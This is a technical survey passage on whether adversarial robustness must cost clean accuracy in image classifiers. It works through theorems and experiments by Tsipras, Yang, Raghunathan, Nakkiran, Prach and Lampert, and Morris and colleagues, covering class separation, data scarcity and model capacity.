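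### Why no classifier can do better

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. If $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a perturbation) satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach using only the first feature. The theorem applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

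The proof uses a single attack, which subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class. Call an input "conflicting" if its first feature points to one label and its weak features come from the distribution for the other, and "agreeing" otherwise. On clean data, 5% of inputs are conflicting. If the classifier's error rates on clean agreeing and conflicting inputs are $e_a$ and $e_c$, then

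$$\delta = 0.95\,e_a + 0.05\,e_c .$$

The attack turns agreeing inputs into conflicting ones and the reverse, so 95% of attacked inputs are conflicting. They follow the same distribution as clean conflicting inputs but have the opposite label. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it is right on the attacked ones exactly as often as it is wrong on the clean ones. Its accuracy under this attack is

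$$0.95\,e_c + 0.05\,e_a .$$

To do well under attack while keeping a clean error of 1%, the classifier should make all its clean errors on conflicting inputs. Its error rate on those inputs is then $0.01/0.05=20\%$, which gives an accuracy under attack of $0.95\times 0.20 = 19\%$.

The outcome depends on the attacker's budget, $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the attacker could only move the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $0.02y$. The averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time, more often than the first feature.

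Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the budget. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels, it was robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is good evidence that clean accuracy and robustness conflict in linear classifiers on real digits, but it doesn't show that they conflict in every classifier. The network of Melis and colleagues, for example, has 98.85% clean accuracy on all ten digits and a certified accuracy of 93.98% at a budget of 0.3.

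### Are real classes far enough apart?

In the constructed task, a small change can make an input look like a typical member of the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether this could happen with real images. For every image in four datasets, it measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird".

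| Dataset | Closest pair of training images with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the team first excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels. In every dataset, the smallest distance between two images with different labels is more than twice the budget, so the permitted changes around two such images never overlap.

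When whole classes are separated like this, a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart and that the budget $\epsilon$ is less than $r$. Let the classifier assign each input to the class with the nearest member. Take an input $x$ from class $y$ and a permitted perturbation $\delta$. The altered input is within $\epsilon$ of class $y$, because $x$ itself belongs to that class. For any member $z$ of another class, the triangle inequality gives

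$$\|(x+\delta)-z\| \;\ge\; \|x-z\| - \|\delta\| \;\ge\; 2r-\epsilon \;>\; \epsilon .$$

Class $y$ is therefore still the nearest, and the classifier is right. Its robust accuracy is 100%, and so is its clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic, and attribute it to current training methods. They also point out that their theorem does not contradict the earlier one, because the two classes overlap in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. They overlap because the first feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer limit.

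### What a separated sample leaves open

Building the perfect classifier in this proof requires knowing every possible member of each class, but a designer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the test images as well as the training images, to try to show that such networks can represent this kind of classifier. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. The result shows that the network could memorise these images robustly, but not that any training method would find a robust classifier that works on new ones.

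Another of their measurements shows that a separated sample proves little about accuracy on new images. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The closest training images with different labels were 0.125 apart, still twice the combined budget of 0.062 for moving both images. By the same proof, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these random labels, but nobody could learn to predict them on new images, with or without an attacker.

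Even the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass this check, although no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on it can have more than 19% robust accuracy. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the version with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The distance is so large because two inputs with that many noisy features nearly always differ a lot in at least one.

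Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual datasets, not the whole distribution. They argue that any close pairs are too rare to appear in the test set. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, even heavily overlapping classes seldom produce a close pair.

A better argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people seem to be both. Several researchers in this debate rely on it. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. The example of people therefore shows that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy, but not that it could also match the 99.5% accuracy of the best standard CIFAR-10 model. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people misclassify some images attacked within the usual budget, so human robustness has limits too.

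### Overlapping classes need not conflict

Overlap between the classes is not enough to force a choice between accuracy and robustness. A formula in Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows when it does. The two classes are normally distributed clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how noisy the features are. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget smaller than the length of $\mu$. The best classifiers are linear, with weights

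$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget.

If every feature is equally noisy and the noise is independent, the two sets of weights point in the same direction. The same classifier is then best both on clean inputs and under attack, even though the classes overlap.

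Robustness and clean accuracy conflict when some features have a weak signal but little noise. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier that is best on clean inputs relies mainly on the second feature and has 99.9% clean accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can almost cancel that feature, reducing accuracy to 62%. The most robust classifier relies less on the second feature and has about 95.5% clean and 82% robust accuracy. More data would not change these figures, because both classifiers are already optimal.

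Prach and Lampert found signs of faint but useful features in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512, the remaining components held only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The last 1,024 components hold just 0.02% of the variance, and a network trained on those alone reached about 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust classifier cannot use directions this faint. The experiment does not show whether the stronger components contain the same information in a form that is harder to learn.

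### Too few examples

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) begins by comparing a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. On test images, the standard network had 95.2% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 87.3%. Both reached 100% on the training images, the adversarially trained one even under attack, so adversarial training lowered accuracy only on images the network had not seen.

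They then constructed a task in which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even though an ideal predictor is both accurate and robust. The predictor outputs a number. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. An attacker may move an input up or down by less than one half, which leaves the correct output unchanged. The ideal predictor is a staircase that is flat around each whole number.

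With 40 training examples, standard training fits a straight line that is nearly right at the whole numbers, where most inputs fall, but wrong between them. Adversarial training requires a flat step around every training example, and the resulting curve fits those few steps but is wrong elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the training set includes every whole number, and adversarial training produces a better predictor than standard training even on clean inputs. Because the loss is convex, training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, so the failure with 40 examples must come from the shortage of data.

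If the correct output is the same for every input, the ideal predictor is constant, and adversarial training helps however small the sample is. Robustness reduces accuracy here only when it requires a more complicated predictor than the examples can determine.

Yang and colleagues also found that robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, reduced this problem. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. A standard network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout closed a large part of the original gap between the robust and standard networks without any new images.

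### How unlabelled data can remove the conflict

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), the same group worked out the mathematics for linear predictors. A version of their three-feature example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the correct output is always

$$y = x_1 + x_3 ,$$

and the attacker may add $(1,1,-1)$ to any input, which leaves $y$ unchanged. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it. Training picks the shortest, as many methods do in effect.

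Standard training gives the weights $(0,0,1)$. Adversarial training must also fit the altered example $(1,1,0)$, whose output is also 1, and gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. This predictor has learned part of the truth about $x_1$, but it has also started to use $x_2$, which has nothing to do with the output. If $x_2$ varies a lot among ordinary inputs, that mistake is costly. Let the features be uncorrelated with a mean of zero, with a variance of 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. The average squared errors on clean inputs are

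$$\text{standard: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \tfrac14(1+10) = 2.75 .$$

The true weights $(1,0,1)$ fit the extra example perfectly, but adding it still made the predictor worse on clean inputs, because choosing the shortest weights ignores how much each feature varies.

Unlabelled inputs reveal that variation. In robust self-training, a standard predictor first labels many unlabelled inputs. Then, among the predictors that fit the labelled examples and keep their output unchanged under every permitted perturbation, training picks the one whose outputs on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard predictor's. In the example, this gives the weights $(\tfrac{10}{11},\tfrac{1}{11},1)$ and an error of about 0.09, far below that of either earlier method.

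Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training produces a predictor whose clean error never exceeds that of the standard one, and whose robust error equals its clean error. The weights that meet the method's requirements form a flat set, which contains the true weights. Robust self-training moves from the standard weights to the nearest point of that set, measuring distance by the average difference in output on real inputs. This move cannot increase the distance to any point in the set, so the new weights are at least as close to the true weights as the standard ones.

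On CIFAR-10, the method narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but did not close it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the unlabelled images and 96.4% with them, so the robust network was still 4.6 points behind when both used the same data.

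### More data does not always narrow the gap

The staircase task and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the gap in clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap can also widen. They studied linear classifiers whose features each have a small mean $\mu_0$ in the direction of the label and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and measured the gap with a simple loss rather than accuracy.

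If the $\ell_\infty$ budget is larger than $\mu_0$, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a fixed positive limit. If the budget is smaller, the gap grows at first and later shrinks towards zero. With $\mu_0=0.03$, $\sigma_0=1$ and a budget of 0.027, the gap keeps growing until the training set has at least 5,100 examples.

This may help explain why experiments seem to disagree. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few examples and hurt it when there were many. When Raghunathan and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the dataset grew. The gap may widen and then narrow as training data increases, and the two teams may have tested different parts of that range. They also disagree about MNIST, where Raghunathan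 and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy and attributed the difference to how they had set the network's starting weights.

A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn from the available examples. Prach and Lampert proved that for any number of training examples there are tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, a perfectly robust one exists, and no learning method achieves even 51% robust accuracy on average. For 50,000 examples, 23 features are enough. The first 22 are each $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A standard classifier can use the last feature alone, but an attacker can set it to zero. A robust classifier must instead get the label from the table, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of its entries.

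This is a worst case, because real labels do not follow an arbitrary table. Still, when Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Robustness may need a more complex classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which data is not the problem. Each of $n$ features equals the label (±1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5. With 40,000 features, a linear classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.99% of the time without an attack. The sum is typically 800 in the direction of the label, but the attacker can move it by 20,000, so the classifier fails under attack.

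Rounding every feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding them undoes the attack completely and does not reduce clean accuracy. But rounding is not linear, so a designer restricted to linear classifiers will see a trade-off that the task does not require. A linear classifier that uses one feature has 51% accuracy with and without an attack, while one that adds three features has 51.5% clean accuracy but only 13% robust accuracy.

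Rounding is a very simple addition, and it works only because the clean features take two values. Nakkiran therefore gives a harder example with the same structure as Prach and Lampert's table. In it, a fragile feature reveals the label, and a robust classifier must instead compute a function that takes exponentially many steps. Such functions are unlikely in nature, as Nakkiran says, but the label might depend on something that is merely too hard for current networks.

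*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) provides some experimental support for this. Three small networks trained on an artificial two-class problem drew much simpler boundaries than robustness required. Giving each point the label of its nearest training example was far more robust.

Raghunathan and colleagues object that networks can fit their training images perfectly under attack. Prach and Lampert found the same for certified networks, even with perturbations much larger than usual. But they add that this shows only that the networks are large enough for the current amount of data. Fitting all possible images robustly could take a much larger network.

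### How far does the best boundary move?

If a classifier may take any form at all, how much must it change to become robust? Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, answered this for tasks with two classes. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error. Within any bounded region, the distance between their decision boundaries is at most

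$$C_0\sqrt{\epsilon}\ \text{ in general,} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_1\,\epsilon\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary is smooth.}$$

The "general" case allows corners but not arbitrarily irregular shapes. The constants do not depend on the budget. The theorem also assumes that the two classes have continuous probability densities, and that one label becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary.

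The proof considers a robust boundary that extends a distance $D$ into a region where the other label is more likely. Switching to that label inside a ball of radius $r$ would reduce the error there. The reduction per unit of the ball's volume is roughly proportional to $D$, because the label probabilities become more unequal further from the Bayes boundary. The switch would also add errors, because an attacker could now push inputs from just outside the ball across its edge. In $d$ dimensions, the added error per unit of the ball's volume is roughly proportional to $d\epsilon/r$. If the boundary is already optimal, the switch cannot reduce the total error, so $D$ is at most of the order of $d\epsilon/r$.

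If the Bayes boundary has corners, the largest ball that is sure to fit has a radius of about $D$. Then $D^2$ is at most of the order of $d\epsilon$, so $D$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits, and $D$ is at most of the order of $d\epsilon$.

The loss of accuracy follows from these distances. Near the Bayes boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so putting an input on the wrong side adds little error. The extra clean error is roughly the width of the misplaced strip times the difference in likelihood within it. Both factors are at most proportional to $D$, so the loss is at most of the order of $D^2$, which is $\epsilon$ in general and $\epsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary.

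The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and present their own as the complementary case. A more flexible classifier would therefore not remove the conflict in the task Tsipras and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible because the new one describes what happens as the budget shrinks while the task stays the same. In the earlier task, the conflict also fades once the budget is well below $\eta$, although the new theorem does not strictly apply there because the task's first feature takes only two values. The new theorem's constant for a smooth boundary grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so for images with thousands of pixel values, the bound may be too loose to rule out a substantial loss at the usual budgets.

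Morris and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for classifiers trained on a finite sample, but the sample has to be enormous. Ignoring smaller factors, the guarantee requires about $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples in general and $\epsilon^{-2d}$ for the better rate. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, even the smaller number is more than $10^{6900}$. Nobody has proved that so many examples are necessary, and Morris and colleagues attribute part of the requirement to their proof technique. The guarantee also assumes that both labels can occur everywhere in the region, which is the opposite of the separation that Yang and colleagues assume.

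### Which losses does each explanation fit?

Accuracy and robustness must conflict only if the classes overlap or come within twice the attacker's budget of each other, since otherwise assigning each input to the nearest class gives no errors on clean or attacked inputs. The attacker must also be able to reverse or hide features that predict the label better than the robust ones do. Under those conditions, neither more data nor a larger network can remove the conflict. If an accurate and robust classifier exists, accuracy can still fall because there are too few examples, the model is too simple to represent that classifier, or training fails to find it.

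A shortage of data may explain much of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points, so the two were not in direct conflict at that level. The gains from unlabelled images and dropout have the same explanation. Limited capacity may explain the results on CIFAR-100, where a network with seven times as many weights improved on both measures.

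Under either explanation, some of the remaining accuracy gap could be unavoidable. The most accurate robust model for CIFAR-10 is nearly four percentage points behind the best standard one, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is almost 14 points. Prach and Lampert showed that standard networks use patterns too faint to survive an attack. If nothing more robust carries the same information, a classifier that gives up those patterns must lose some accuracy, as happens in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

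The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which changes the model has to withstand. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten rotations and shifts of each image, and its clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for a standard network. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss grew quickly with the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Including unaltered images in the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

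All the explanations predict a larger loss at a larger budget, so these figures are not evidence for one over another. A better test would be to train the same large network on more and more new images, both with and without attacks. If the gap in clean accuracy levelled off above zero, and at the same value for larger networks, that would be strong evidence that part of the loss is unavoidable.
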